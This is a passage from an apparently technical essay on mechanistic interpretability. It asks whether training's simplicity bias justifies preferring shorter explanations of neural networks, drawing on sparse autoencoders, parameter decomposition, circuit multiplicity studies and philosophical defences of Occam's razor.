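For one layer of the language model GPT-2, an ordinary autoencoder uses about 65 features from a dictionary of 25,000. At 7 bits per strength, that comes to 1,405 bits for each token (a word or part of a word). Sending the layer's 768 raw activations takes 5,376 bits. At the other extreme is a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. It needs only one active feature, so it is as sparse as possible, but it explains nothing. By the formula it takes about 2,006 bits per token. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.)

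Ranking by sparsity therefore puts the useless dictionary first, while ranking by description length puts the ordinary autoencoder first. The comparison is a little unfair, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the autoencoder loses some information and the alternatives lose none. It also leaves out the size of the dictionary, which has to be stored only once. At 8 bits per number, the ordinary dictionary takes about 154 million bits, and the savings over raw activations make up for that after about 39,000 tokens. That is a small overhead for a computer, but a person would first have to learn what 25,000 features mean.

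#### When to give a combination its own feature

The two measures also differ on *feature splitting*, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones. Suppose a layer can contain a vector for A, a vector for B, both, or neither. A dictionary could have two features, A and B, or three that never occur together: "A and not B", "B and not A", and "A and B". The second dictionary is sparser because it needs only one feature, rather than two, when both vectors are present.

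Which takes fewer bits depends on the data. Suppose A and B are each present 10% of the time, and the sender encodes each feature separately, using the best code for how often it occurs.

| How often both are present | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 8% (strongly correlated) | 0.938 bits | 0.685 bits |

Description length thus avoids splitting in the first case and favours it in the second. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that changing the measure solved the problem of undesired splitting. The new measure does give a rule for when to split, but the rule depends on how often A and B occur together in the texts a researcher uses. Someone who studied the same weights on different texts could get a different "simplest" explanation.

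The difference in length also comes entirely from encoding the features separately. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four situations, so a code that accounted for dependencies between features would need the same number of bits for each. Ayonrinde and colleagues want separate encoding for the sake of human readers. They require *independent additivity*, meaning that a reader can understand each feature alone and then combine the results. Without it, a reader of a 25,000-entry dictionary might have to consider more than 300 million pairs of features. The requirement is sensible for an explanation, but it means that the ranking comes from the limits of human readers and that nothing about how the network was trained supports it.

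#### Strokes and digits

In their main experiment, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders to about the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits and compared their features. The sparsest autoencoders learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the densest learned small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned longer line segments, like pen strokes, that could appear in several digits.

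The experiment supports a link between short descriptions and ones that people find natural and readable, which is only part of step 3. The autoencoders described images rather than a trained classifier, so the experiment could not test whether the strokes matched a classifier's mechanism.

### Short descriptions of the weights

Activations are the results of a network's computations, whereas its mechanism is in the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore apply the idea of description length to the weights directly. They point out that listing what every neuron does would be a perfectly accurate description of a network but an unnecessarily long one. Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), looks for a set of components that meet three conditions:

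1. The components add up to the network's original weights.
2. As few of them as possible are needed to reproduce the output on any given input.
3. Each component is as simple as possible, which here means that its weight matrices have low rank and that it spans few layers.

A matrix of rank one responds to only one direction in its input. If it has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it can be specified with 2,000 numbers instead of a million. Low rank is therefore a reasonable measure of description length, but it is also another language, in which some matrices are shorter to describe than others. By this measure, a rank-one matrix made from 2,000 random numbers is simpler than a matrix that copies 100 numbers from its input to its output, which has rank 100, even though the random one would take far longer to describe in words.

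The team tested APD on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance. The first had to store more features than it had dimensions, so the features overlapped. The second had to compute more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread those functions over several layers. APD recovered the mechanisms in all three, with small errors. So looking for the shortest description can find the true mechanism when its parts are simple in APD's sense.

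APD needed too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings for larger networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a more robust version that needs less compute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then decomposed a complete four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Its method, VPD, breaks the weight matrices into rank-one pieces. For each input, it predicts which pieces matter, then searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage. Training against these worst cases makes it harder for the method to leave out something the network needs.

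The results are the best evidence here for step 3. Many of the pieces had recognisable roles, including some spread over several attention heads. For example, one pair of pieces detected the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also changed how the model predicted emoticons by editing a single piece by hand, which would be difficult if their account of that piece were badly wrong. The method doesn't reward pieces for being understandable to people, so their readability is some evidence that short descriptions in this language tend to suit human readers. However, the researchers traced only a few behaviours in detail, and a recognisable role for each piece doesn't guarantee a short account of how thousands of them work together.

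#### How much to leave out

The decomposition also shows that short explanations are short partly because they leave things out. The team searched for harmful combinations of "unimportant" pieces to remove, and measured how far the model's output probabilities moved using KL divergence, which is zero if they don't move at all. The divergence was 0.83 after about 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of pieces that the description omits can change the output drastically.

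Bushnaq and colleagues think better methods would reduce this damage, but they don't expect or even want to eliminate it. They believe the omitted pieces are slightly involved in the computation but matter only in extremely rare combinations, so leaving them out makes the description much shorter and keeps it accurate in almost every case anyone cares about. They suggest a future version could offer a range of descriptions of the same computation, from short and rough to long and exact.

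That seems right, but it means the shortest explanation of a mechanism depends on how accurate the explanation has to be. Two researchers who tolerate different amounts of error can both follow the method correctly and reach different explanations. VPD can also group its pieces into larger components, and the grouping depends on an adjustable number that controls the trade-off between having few components and having simple ones. The team did not tune this number carefully, and they say the grouping they report may not be the best.

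### Explanations as proofs

Researchers can use *compact proofs* to measure an explanation by how much computation it saves. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe it, a researcher turns the explanation into a program that takes the network's weights and proves a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation makes the proof *compact*, meaning it takes little computation, and the bound *tight*, meaning it is close to the network's actual accuracy. These aims conflict, so the best explanations improve one without sacrificing the other.

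Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs and is meant to copy the first. A brute-force proof runs the network on all 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and gives its exact accuracy without using any explanation. A researcher who believes that the network ignores the other 19 inputs can try a proof that takes less computation. This proof uses the weights to calculate an upper bound on how much those inputs can change the output score, say 0.3. It then checks both values of the first input. If the score is on the correct side of the threshold by more than 0.3 each time, the network is always correct. But the bound may be too high, because the 19 inputs might never all shift the score in the same direction at once. With a larger bound, the proof could fail to show anything about a network that makes no mistakes.

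A simple but false explanation would therefore give a poor bound, because the calculated effect would be large if the network actually relied on the second input. Counting words or features does not penalize false explanations, which can have very few of either. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, Gross and colleagues (2024) found that explanations closer to the real mechanism led to tighter bounds and shorter proofs.

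But this measure counts computing steps, so it is a poor guide to whether people can read the explanation. It also gives no reason to prefer either explanation of XOR, since checking all four inputs already takes about as little computation as a proof can. For a large model like GPT-2, brute force is impossible because there are more than 10⁶⁰⁰ possible inputs of 128 tokens. Nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds from explanations of models much larger than those tested so far.

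### Simple programs in an unfamiliar instruction set

Most networks look messy when researchers examine their internals, which seems to be evidence against the idea that training finds simple programs. Furman replies that a network may run a simple program in an instruction set people don't know.

Furman's main example is a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording used the methods of neuroscience to examine the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran Atari games. They recorded the activity of its transistors and disabled them one at a time to see which games stopped working. These methods did not reveal how the chip worked. The chip runs programs, but the subroutines and variables that make up a game don't correspond to particular transistors. The same transistor can help to calculate the score, draw a character and play a sound. Furman thinks that neurons with several apparently unrelated roles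 may be confusing for the same reason. On this view, the networks that researchers have explained neatly are unusually easy to read, and the others may be just as orderly.

The example shows that failing to find a simple mechanism is weak evidence that there isn't one. But engineers designed the 6502 to run programs, and we have their documentation. Nobody has that kind of independent evidence for a trained network. Without it, the claim that a network is "simple in an unknown language" is very hard to test, because everything is simple in some language. Someone who believes the claim could count a neat network as confirmation and explain a messy one by saying that we haven't found the right language yet.

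The claim is easier to test if the description of the instruction set counts towards the total length. The 6502's instruction set passes this test easily, because one manual is enough to make sense of every game written for the chip. For neural networks, the corresponding evidence would be a set of primitives, found in some behaviours or models, that shortened the descriptions of many others. VPD's rank-one pieces could be tested this way. Measures that don't depend on human concepts, such as the learning coefficient, could also show that a network is simpler than it looks, but they wouldn't identify its program.

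Furman's reply may justify step 2, but only by giving up step 3 for the networks it covers. Suppose a network's true program is 500 bits long in its own instruction set, and people need a 50,000-bit manual to understand that instruction set. For a human reader, the true explanation is then 50,500 bits long. A false explanation in familiar terms might take 2,000 bits, so a researcher who chose the shorter explanation would choose the false one, even though training had found a very simple mechanism.

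## What the bias can decide among equally faithful explanations

According to step 4, the shorter of two equally faithful explanations is more likely to be true. If both fit the test results perfectly, the simplicity bias can help decide between them only by giving them different priors, and the difference has to be large if there are many rival explanations.

### Counting the rivals

The fullest count comes from the XOR experiments of Méloux and colleagues. The network was small enough for them to list the candidate explanations and test them all. They worked in two directions:

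- *Circuit first.* They looked for circuits that reproduced XOR without error and found 85. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning logic gates to its neurons. On average, 535.8 interpretations fitted each circuit.
- *Algorithm first.* They took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for neurons that could carry out each step. They found 159 minimal mappings (ones without superfluous neurons) that passed every intervention test.

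The circuit-first count alone comes to about 45,500 explanations, for a function whose whole table is four bits long.

Larger networks had far more explanations. Méloux and colleagues also trained networks on several logic functions at once, which leaves less spare capacity for each function, but the explanations were still not unique. A larger network trained on MNIST digits also had more than one explanation. They concluded that preferring sparse explanations could not single one out, because many incompatible explanations remained after they selected for sparsity.

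As a rough calculation, suppose each extra bit of length halves an explanation's prior, and the shortest explanation has 45,500 rivals that are all k bits longer. The shortest is more likely than all its rivals together only if 2^k is greater than 45,500, so k must be at least 16. If it takes five or six bits to specify a gate and its inputs, every rival would have to be about three gates longer. The two formulas for XOR differ in length by one gate in some languages and are equally long in others.

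XOR has only four possible inputs, so explanations fit it unusually easily. But findings in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), from Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, suggest that the problem persists well beyond toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes tests of every subset of particular groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

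Size can sometimes single out one set of components. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied five language models with the same architecture as GPT-2 small that differed only in their random seed. The models had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Each model has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 possible pairs, and in each model exactly one pair was enough to carry the answer. This identifies which heads carry the answer, but not what algorithm they carry out.

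### A case with three circuits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers give explanations prior probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. Its smallest example is a network that copies a yes-or-no input to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is on. Three circuits reproduce its outputs perfectly: A alone, B alone, and A with B. (To test a circuit, the researcher sets the nodes outside it to 0.)

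Suppose that each extra node halves a circuit's prior. The probabilities then change as follows.

| Evidence so far | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| The network's outputs for both inputs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| With input 0, forcing A on gives output 1 | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| With input 0, forcing B on also gives output 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Observing the outputs does not change the simplicity prior's ranking of the three circuits, because all three predict them. The prior also cannot choose between A alone and B alone, since swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that no preference that treats A and B alike can select a single explanation here. The interventions select the largest of the three circuits, which the simplicity prior had ranked last.

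The prior caused no lasting error, because two interventions gave enough evidence to outweigh it. But a researcher who stopped after the second row would have reached the wrong conclusion by relying on it.

### When both explanations imply the same function

No published source seems to derive the next three results in this form. Each follows from the definitions and a line or two of probability theory.

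Let M be a mechanism and f the function it computes. Every network that runs M also computes f, so

P(M) = P(f) × P(M | f),

where P(M | f) is the share of networks computing f that do so by M. If M₁ and M₂ both compute f, then

P(M₁) / P(M₂) = P(M₁ | f) / P(M₂ | f).

P(f) cancels, so it makes no difference how strongly training favours simple functions. This means that none of the experiments about which functions networks learn, the best evidence for step 1, bear directly on this kind of dispute.

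The odds depend entirely on P(M | f), the subject of step 2. Calculating them from learning coefficients is one attempt to estimate it. A more direct method is to train many networks on the same task and count the mechanisms they learn. He and colleagues did something close to this with 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence of bits one at a time and report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that encoded the answer. A set qualified if replacing its activations with those from another sequence changed the output to match that sequence more than 90% of the time.

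| Units in the smallest sufficient set | Networks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 1 |

Judging by these counts, a 31st network is about twice as likely to use three units as two. Training favoured small circuits here, but not the smallest. The counts depend on the 90% threshold, and the number of units is only one aspect of a mechanism. Still, a prior based on counts like these is a much better-supported description of training than a general preference for short explanations.

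Another argument for shorter explanations doesn't depend on facts about training. If one explanation only adds details to another, the shorter one is at least as probable, because every network that fits the longer one also fits the shorter one. But two such explanations are compatible, so the argument doesn't help us choose between rival explanations.

Even a strong prior over mechanisms stops mattering once somebody makes the right measurements. He and colleagues constructed two small noisy systems, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs follow exactly the same probabilities at a chosen delay. Setting the input and reading the output at that delay cannot distinguish them, however many trials are run. Recording one internal unit gives expected odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the true system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four.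 At those rates, overturning a prior of a million to one against the true system would take about 80 trials with one unit and fewer than 20 with all four.

Their general theorem makes the same point. Let D* be the information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest mechanism that would make a claim about it false. If D* is zero, no experiment of that design can establish the claim. Otherwise, a procedure that is sure to establish the claim when it is true, with an error rate of at most α, needs on average at least

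log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α at 5% and a D* of 0.1, that is about 30 trials. Simplicity appears nowhere in the formula. An experimenter whose tests have a D* of zero can fall back on a prior, but can often do better by recording something else.

### When they disagree on untested inputs

Two explanations can agree on every tested input and still imply different functions. P(f) then does not cancel, and the simplicity bias gives a reason to prefer one of them.

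Suppose a network has 20 yes-or-no inputs. According to one explanation, it always outputs its first input. According to another, it does so except on one combination of inputs, where it outputs the opposite. Suppose the first function has a complexity of 30 bits. There are 2²⁰ combinations, so specifying the exception takes another 20 bits, which gives the second function a complexity of 50 bits. If a function's prior probability P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), where K is its complexity, the first function is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as probable as the second. A thousand random tests would miss the exception 99.9% of the time, so the prior is much more informative than the tests.

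Those odds assume more than anyone has proved. The known result only gives an upper bound on each function's probability, and the 30-bit function's probability could be far below its bound. If the simple function had probability 2⁻⁵⁵ and the complex one 2⁻⁵⁰, the complex one would be 32 times as probable. How fast the bound falls with complexity also depends on the network. If each extra bit lowers it by a factor of √2 instead of 2, the two functions' bounds differ by a factor of about a thousand.

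There is a subtler problem, too. The million-to-one odds are against one particular exception, but the exception could be at any of about a million combinations. With P(f) proportional to 2^(−K), all the one-exception functions together are about as probable as the plain rule:

2²⁰ × 2⁻⁵⁰ = 2⁻³⁰.

So the prior counts heavily against any specific exception, but hardly at all against there being an exception somewhere. Specifying that there is an exception would take a few more bits, which favors the plain rule slightly. Real networks may also produce isolated exceptions much less often than the ceiling allows, because their outputs tend to vary smoothly. The bias gives much stronger reason to reject functions unrelated to the rule, which can fit a thousand tests only by luck.

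When both explanations are written down, researchers usually don't need the prior. The second explanation specifies the input on which their predictions differ, so running the network once on that input shows which is right. The prior is more useful when researchers can't find or produce such an input, or have to choose which of many possible disagreements to check.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, in a position that depended on the class. A network could classify these images by the object or by the box, and the two explanations agree on every image where the box is in its usual place. The box is a much easier cue, so the simplicity bias favours the explanation that the network uses the box. Moving the boxes to random positions confirmed this explanation. The accuracy of networks trained with boxes fell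 substantially, while networks trained without them did as well as before.

Lubana and colleagues say these networks have different mechanisms, and they define a network's mechanism by the input changes that don't affect its performance. In this report's terms, the networks compute different functions, as do the ones that could use either the digit or the vehicle in Shah and colleagues' images.

Some disputes about circuits may also be about functions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that circuits obtained through different but equally defensible analysis choices are not functionally interchangeable. In such cases, a researcher should look for an input on which the circuits give different outputs, and compare those outputs with the full network's, before asking which circuit is simpler.

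### Whether there is a fact to be uncertain about

Step 4 assumes that one of the two explanations is true and the other false. That can fail even when both satisfy every criterion.

Equally faithful explanations may describe the network at different levels. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simplified causal model whose outputs stay close enough to a circuit's. By this definition, every circuit is a trivial interpretation of itself, and choosing coarser variables produces others. These interpretations can all be true at once, so it makes no sense to ask which is more likely to be true.

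A network may also do the same thing in more than one way. For the network with two copies of its input, "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" are each partly right, and the complete explanation is longer because it includes both. Large models can have this redundancy too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work on a production-scale language model in which several parallel pathways write the answer during step-by-step reasoning, each drawing on a different part of the text. A preference for short explanations would encourage a researcher to report only one of these pathways.

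The choice is hardest when two different algorithms, at the same level and for the same part of the network, pass every test run so far. A realist, who thinks that a network implements one particular algorithm, can reply that an untried test would separate them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't reject realism, but points out that the evidence has to single out an algorithm before a realist can claim to have found it. It argues that the researcher's purpose determines which kind of description is appropriate. Once the researcher has chosen the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, it is an objective matter which explanation does best, though several may tie.

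If no possible test could distinguish the two algorithms, it is unclear what a 70% probability for one of them would mean, because no fact about the network would make that one right and the other wrong. A researcher could still choose the shorter explanation because it is easier to use. Méloux and colleagues suggest that any explanation that helps predict or control a network may be good enough, and that only someone who insists on a unique explanation needs stricter criteria.

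### What stricter criteria add

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested circuits more strictly than usual. Instead of checking a sample of inputs, they used software that can prove a circuit's output stays within a set distance of the network's for every input in a continuous region. They also proved agreement across the whole range of values that neurons outside the circuit could take for inputs in such a region, rather than setting those neurons to zero or to an average. On standard image networks, extremely small changes were enough to break the faithfulness of circuits found by sampling. Some explanations that looked equally good would therefore not be equally faithful under these tests.

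Another way to be stricter is to require a smaller circuit. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four versions of this requirement, using a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six internal nodes. Node v₁ copies x₂, nodes v₂ and v₃ copy x₁, nodes v₄ and v₅ each compute the XOR of the inputs, and v₆ is always 0. The output is the XOR of all six nodes, which equals x₂.

| Minimality | Requirement | Example |
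|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | there is at least one component whose removal breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

Of the 64 possible subsets of nodes, 16 reproduce the output perfectly. Five of these are subset-minimal, and only v₁ is cardinally minimal. Requiring cardinal minimality therefore leaves one explanation, "the network copies x₂ through v₁". But the full network combines all six nodes, however wastefully, and flipping any of the other five also flips its output, which this explanation fails to predict.

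Stricter tests and stricter minimality both shorten the list of explanations, but only the tests do so by gathering evidence about the network. Minimality discards explanations because they are long, so anyone who uses it as a guide to truth is already relying on step 4. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows that if at least one candidate answers every question about the network correctly, asking more questions can only reduce the number of candidates that answer them all correctly. With stricter tests, we therefore rely less on a prior to choose among them.

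Adding tests does not always bring agreement, because researchers must also choose how to intervene. In one study in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with ones from other inputs. If a backup pathway operates only in certain contexts, nobody knows in advance which intervention will reveal it.

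### What the weights already settle

The simplicity bias is a fact about how training produces networks, whereas an explanation is a claim about one finished network, whose weights are all available to anyone who has the file. If someone built a network by hand with exactly the same weights as a trained one, the same explanations would be true of both, even though only one was trained.

Let E be an explanation, w the complete weights and T everything about how the network was trained. Then

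P(E | w, T) = P(E | w).

The weights *screen off* the training history: once you fully account for the weights, the history adds nothing. If it is clear what would make E true, P(E | w) is either 0 or 1. In the two-neuron XOR networks, for example, you can tell from the weights and thresholds which mechanism each network uses, so it would be odd to consult a theory of training instead.

The simplicity bias may still have a role, because nobody can take a large network's weights fully into account. Someone can have the weights without knowing everything that follows from them, just as someone can know the definition of π without knowing its trillionth digit. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so there are about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of heads that might form a circuit. He et al. tested all 16,384 subsets of only the 14 most influential heads.

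Faster computers won't necessarily solve this. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, prove that understanding circuits remains computationally hard even if many other obstacles disappear, and that approximation does not avoid the difficulty. Such proofs usually concern the worst case, so a typical trained network may be easier. Less demanding goals also take much less computation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, introduced quasi-minimal circuits, which guarantee very little but can be found with a number of tests that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, or roughly seven tests for 144 heads.

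For a real investigator, then, the training history can be evidence about the result of a calculation that nobody has done. Another experiment by Lubana and colleagues shows how useful it can be. They trained networks on images of which 60% had the telltale box, then trained them further on 2,500 images without boxes. With a small learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small, the final networks gave these results:

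| Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% |
| Box in the usual position for the class | 98.7% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% |
| Box kept, object replaced | 90.1% |

Somebody who had the weights but tested the network only on ordinary photographs would see a mediocre but normal image classifier. If they also knew about the boxes and the preference for easy cues, they would suspect that the network still relied on the boxes, and they would know what to test. Once they had the test result, they would no longer need the suspicion.

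A network's training history is most useful when the network is large, because investigators can work out a smaller share of what the weights imply than they can for a small network. But the evidence that training favours simple mechanisms comes mainly from small networks.

### Simplicity as a guide to search

A researcher can look for simple explanations first without believing that they are likelier to be true. There are far fewer small candidates than large ones, so checking them first is cheap. With 144 attention heads, the numbers are:

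| Heads in the circuit | Sets to test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 10,296 |
| 3 | 487,344 |
| 4 | 17,178,876 |

If every test takes the same time, the search is quickest on average when it starts with the group where each test is most likely to succeed. There are about 35 times as many sets of four heads as sets of three, so it makes sense to try the sets of three first unless a four-head circuit is more than 35 times as likely as a three-head one. Even someone who thinks training slightly favours larger circuits should search in this order.

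The simplicity bias can also suggest which simple candidates to try. A researcher who knows that a network learned modular addition with weight decay has good reason to look for a few trigonometric frequencies first. A wrong guess wastes some computing time, but it need not lead to a false belief, because the researcher tests each candidate anyway.

A search that starts with the smallest circuits can stop too soon. In the network with two copies of its input, it will stop at A, which reproduces every output on its own. An easy precaution is to disable the circuit the search found and run the network again. If the network still gives the right answers, as this one would, something outside the circuit can do the same job, and the search should continue.

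## How the argument differs from Occam's razor in science

Scientists have long preferred simple theories, a preference usually called *Occam's razor*. If the razor has a justification that holds for any subject, researchers can apply it to networks without knowing anything about training, and the four-step argument is unnecessary.

Simple theories are easier to remember, manipulate and test, as the philosopher Elliott Sober notes in *When is the simpler theory better?*. It is harder to explain why simplicity should tell us anything about what the world is like. Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, presents this problem as a dilemma. If we already know that the truth is simple, we don't need the razor, and if we don't know, it is unclear what entitles us to assume it. The four-step argument relies on the claim that we do know something of this kind about trained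 networks, because we have studied how training works. Most defences of the razor in science can't draw on such knowledge.

### Simplicity as a basic principle

Some philosophers think the razor needs no further support. In *Simplicity as Evidence of Truth* (1997), quoted in *Is Simplicity Evidence of Truth?* (2007), Richard Swinburne argues that if several theories have equal scope, make the data equally probable and fit background knowledge equally well, the simplest is most probably true. In his essay *Simplitatea ca dovada a adevarului* (the same title in Romanian), he calls this an ultimate a priori principle, meaning that we know it without evidence and can't derive it from anything more basic.

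If Swinburne is right, step 4 doesn't depend on steps 1 to 3. But the principle gives a researcher who doubts it no reason to accept it, and the condition about background knowledge is hard to meet for networks. Suppose a researcher is comparing the two explanations of XOR and knows that training used weight decay. In the earlier calculation, weight decay favoured the two-case mechanism, which has the longer formula in AND, OR and NOT. The researcher's background knowledge then fits the longer explanation better, so Swinburne's thesis no longer supports choosing the shorter one.

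Swinburne also argues that we should accept whichever theory of a narrow region makes our theory of the whole world simplest, even if it isn't the simplest theory of that region alone. He thinks the two are normally the same. But they may differ for a single network, because it is a very narrow region and a good theory of the whole world would include how gradient descent works.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on general philosophical grounds of this kind. They rank simplicity among the three most important explanatory virtues, cite Swinburne for the claim that it can be evidence of truth, and refer readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler for a fuller defence. They don't appeal to the simplicity bias of training. Their closest remark is that models develop internal structures that compress information as they learn to generalise, and that good explanations should uncover these structures.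 Even if good explanations should do this, it doesn't follow that the shorter of two descriptions is more likely to be right.

Their framework can include facts about training. They define an explanation's prior as P(E | B), where E is the explanation and B is the background theory. If B includes how the network was trained, the prior could favour short explanations for some networks and not for others.

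### Simpler models and better predictions

Malcolm Forster and Sober defend the razor without assuming that the truth is simple. In *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994), they use a result that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. It estimates how accurately a model will predict new data, using the score

log L − k.

L is the probability that the model gives the existing data once its adjustable numbers have their best-fitting values, and k is how many adjustable numbers it has. The model with the highest score should predict best. (Statisticians usually multiply the score by −2 and choose the lowest.)

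The penalty corrects for overfitting. Adjusting a number in the model to fit the data also fits some of the random noise in them. On average, this raises log L by about 1/2 on the old data and lowers it by about 1/2 on an equal amount of new data, so log L on the old data overstates the model's fit to new data by about 1 for each adjustable number.

One model of a coin has no adjustable parameters and assumes that the coin is fair. Another estimates the chance of heads from the data.

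| Heads in 100 tosses | Score of the fair model | Score of the adjustable model | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | −69.3 | −68.8 − 1 = −69.8 | Fair |
| 60 | −69.3 | −67.3 − 1 = −68.3 | Adjustable |

The adjustable model always fits at least as well, but with 55 heads the improvement is too small to justify the extra number.

However, a model can predict better and still be false. Suppose the coin really lands heads 52% of the time. The fair model is false, but on the score's logarithmic scale its predictions are only 0.0008 per toss worse than predictions that use the true chance. A model that estimates the chance from 100 tosses does worse by about 0.005 per toss on average. The false model predicts better until there are more than about 600 tosses to learn from.

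Kelly objects that such arguments concern prediction and not truth, since they still apply when we know in advance that the truth is complex. He adds that a model chosen to predict passive observations can be far off in predicting the effects of an intervention. This matters for networks because an explanation of a network has to predict what happens when an experimenter changes its internals.

Akaike's penalty does apply when researchers fit an explanation's numbers to noisy measurements, but it doesn't penalize length itself. Neither explanation of XOR has any adjustable numbers, so their scores are equal however many gates they use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a similar formula, the logarithm of an explanation's accuracy, minus its complexity, to define whether it is *hard to vary*, meaning that small edits only make it worse. The resemblance is superficial, because Akaike's result justifies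 subtracting 1 for each fitted number but nothing for an extra gate or a longer sentence.

### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly's own defence concerns how investigators reach the truth over time. He imagines a scientist trying to find out which *effects* exist, where an effect is an observation that rules out a simpler theory. For example, measurements of a seemingly constant quantity always leave room for a very slight slope, which better instruments might reveal next year or in a century. Only effects that exist ever appear, but they can stay hidden for an arbitrarily long time.

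Suppose only one effect is in question. A scientist who follows the razor says "no effect" until the effect appears, and so changes their mind at most once. A less cautious scientist starts by saying that the effect exists. If it keeps failing to appear, they must eventually switch to "no effect", because otherwise they would never reach the truth in a world without it. But the effect may still appear after they switch, and then they have to change their mind a second time.

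Kelly proves a general version of this. He compares strategies by their number of errors, their number of changes of mind and how late those changes come, each in the worst case for a given number of effects still to appear. The efficient strategies are exactly those that choose only the simplest theory compatible with the data and keep it as long as it remains the simplest.

The razor's advantage need not hold on average. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the effect doesn't exist, a 60% chance that it appears before the less cautious scientist would give up on it, and a 10% chance that it appears later. The scientist who follows the razor can expect 0.7 changes of mind (0.6 + 0.1), while the less cautious scientist can expect only 0.5 (0.3 + 2 × 0.1). To guarantee an advantage on average, we would have to give the simple answer a probability of at least one half, which Kelly regards as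 begging the question.

Kelly (2004) compares following the razor to taking the freeway, which can be the best route even if the entrance is in the opposite direction from the destination. On his account, the razor leads to the truth without indicating where the truth is now. Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, objects that such a defence gives us no confidence in the content of the theories the razor recommends. Whether or not that is a serious problem for science, it means Kelly's argument can't support step 4, that the shorter explanation is more likely to be true.

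Kelly's argument gives another reason to start a search with the smallest circuits. Even in such a search, networks differ from Kelly's problem, because researchers have much more control over when effects appear. They can disable a neuron to test its role instead of waiting for an effect to appear by chance, and only computing time limits how many combinations they can test.

### A prior over every program

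Solomonoff induction, the idealised search over all programs, seems to offer a mathematical proof of the razor. Its prior for a sequence σ is the chance that a universal computer produces σ from random bits. Those bits begin with a particular program of n bits with probability 2^(−n), so the prior is the sum

Q(σ) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

over all the minimal programs p that make the computer output something beginning with σ, where |p| is the length of p in bits. Sequences with short programs therefore get high probabilities.

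Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, examines an argument people make for the razor: predictors that use Solomonoff's prior favour simplicity and are provably reliable, so favouring simplicity leads to the truth. He rejects this justification as circular. A Solomonoff predictor is equivalent to a weighted average of all *effective* predictors, roughly those whose predictions a computer can approximate. Bayesian averages of this kind converge on the right probabilities if the true source of the data is among the predictors being averaged and has some weight at the start. So the proof assumes that the source is effective and concludes that the predictor is reliable under that same assumption.

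The proof doesn't need the weights to favour simplicity. In *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), Sterkenburg gives a bound for averages in general. On any data, the average's total loss exceeds that of predictor i by at most −log w(i), where w(i) is the starting weight of predictor i. Suppose we give a weight of 1/2 to some thousand-line program and one in a million to a one-line program. If the one-line program is right, the average's total loss exceeds that program's by at most about 20 bits, however long the data continue. Favouring simplicity would have saved most of those bits, but only because the right program in this example was simple.

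The four-step argument is about one kind of machine, so it avoids this objection without having to show that simplicity is a reliable guide in every computable world. Experiments on that machine can support or undermine the argument.

### Parsimony and background knowledge

Sober asks when simplicity is evidence and why. He describes two "parsimony paradigms". One is the statistical approach that he and Forster defend. In the other, the simpler hypothesis makes the observations more probable.

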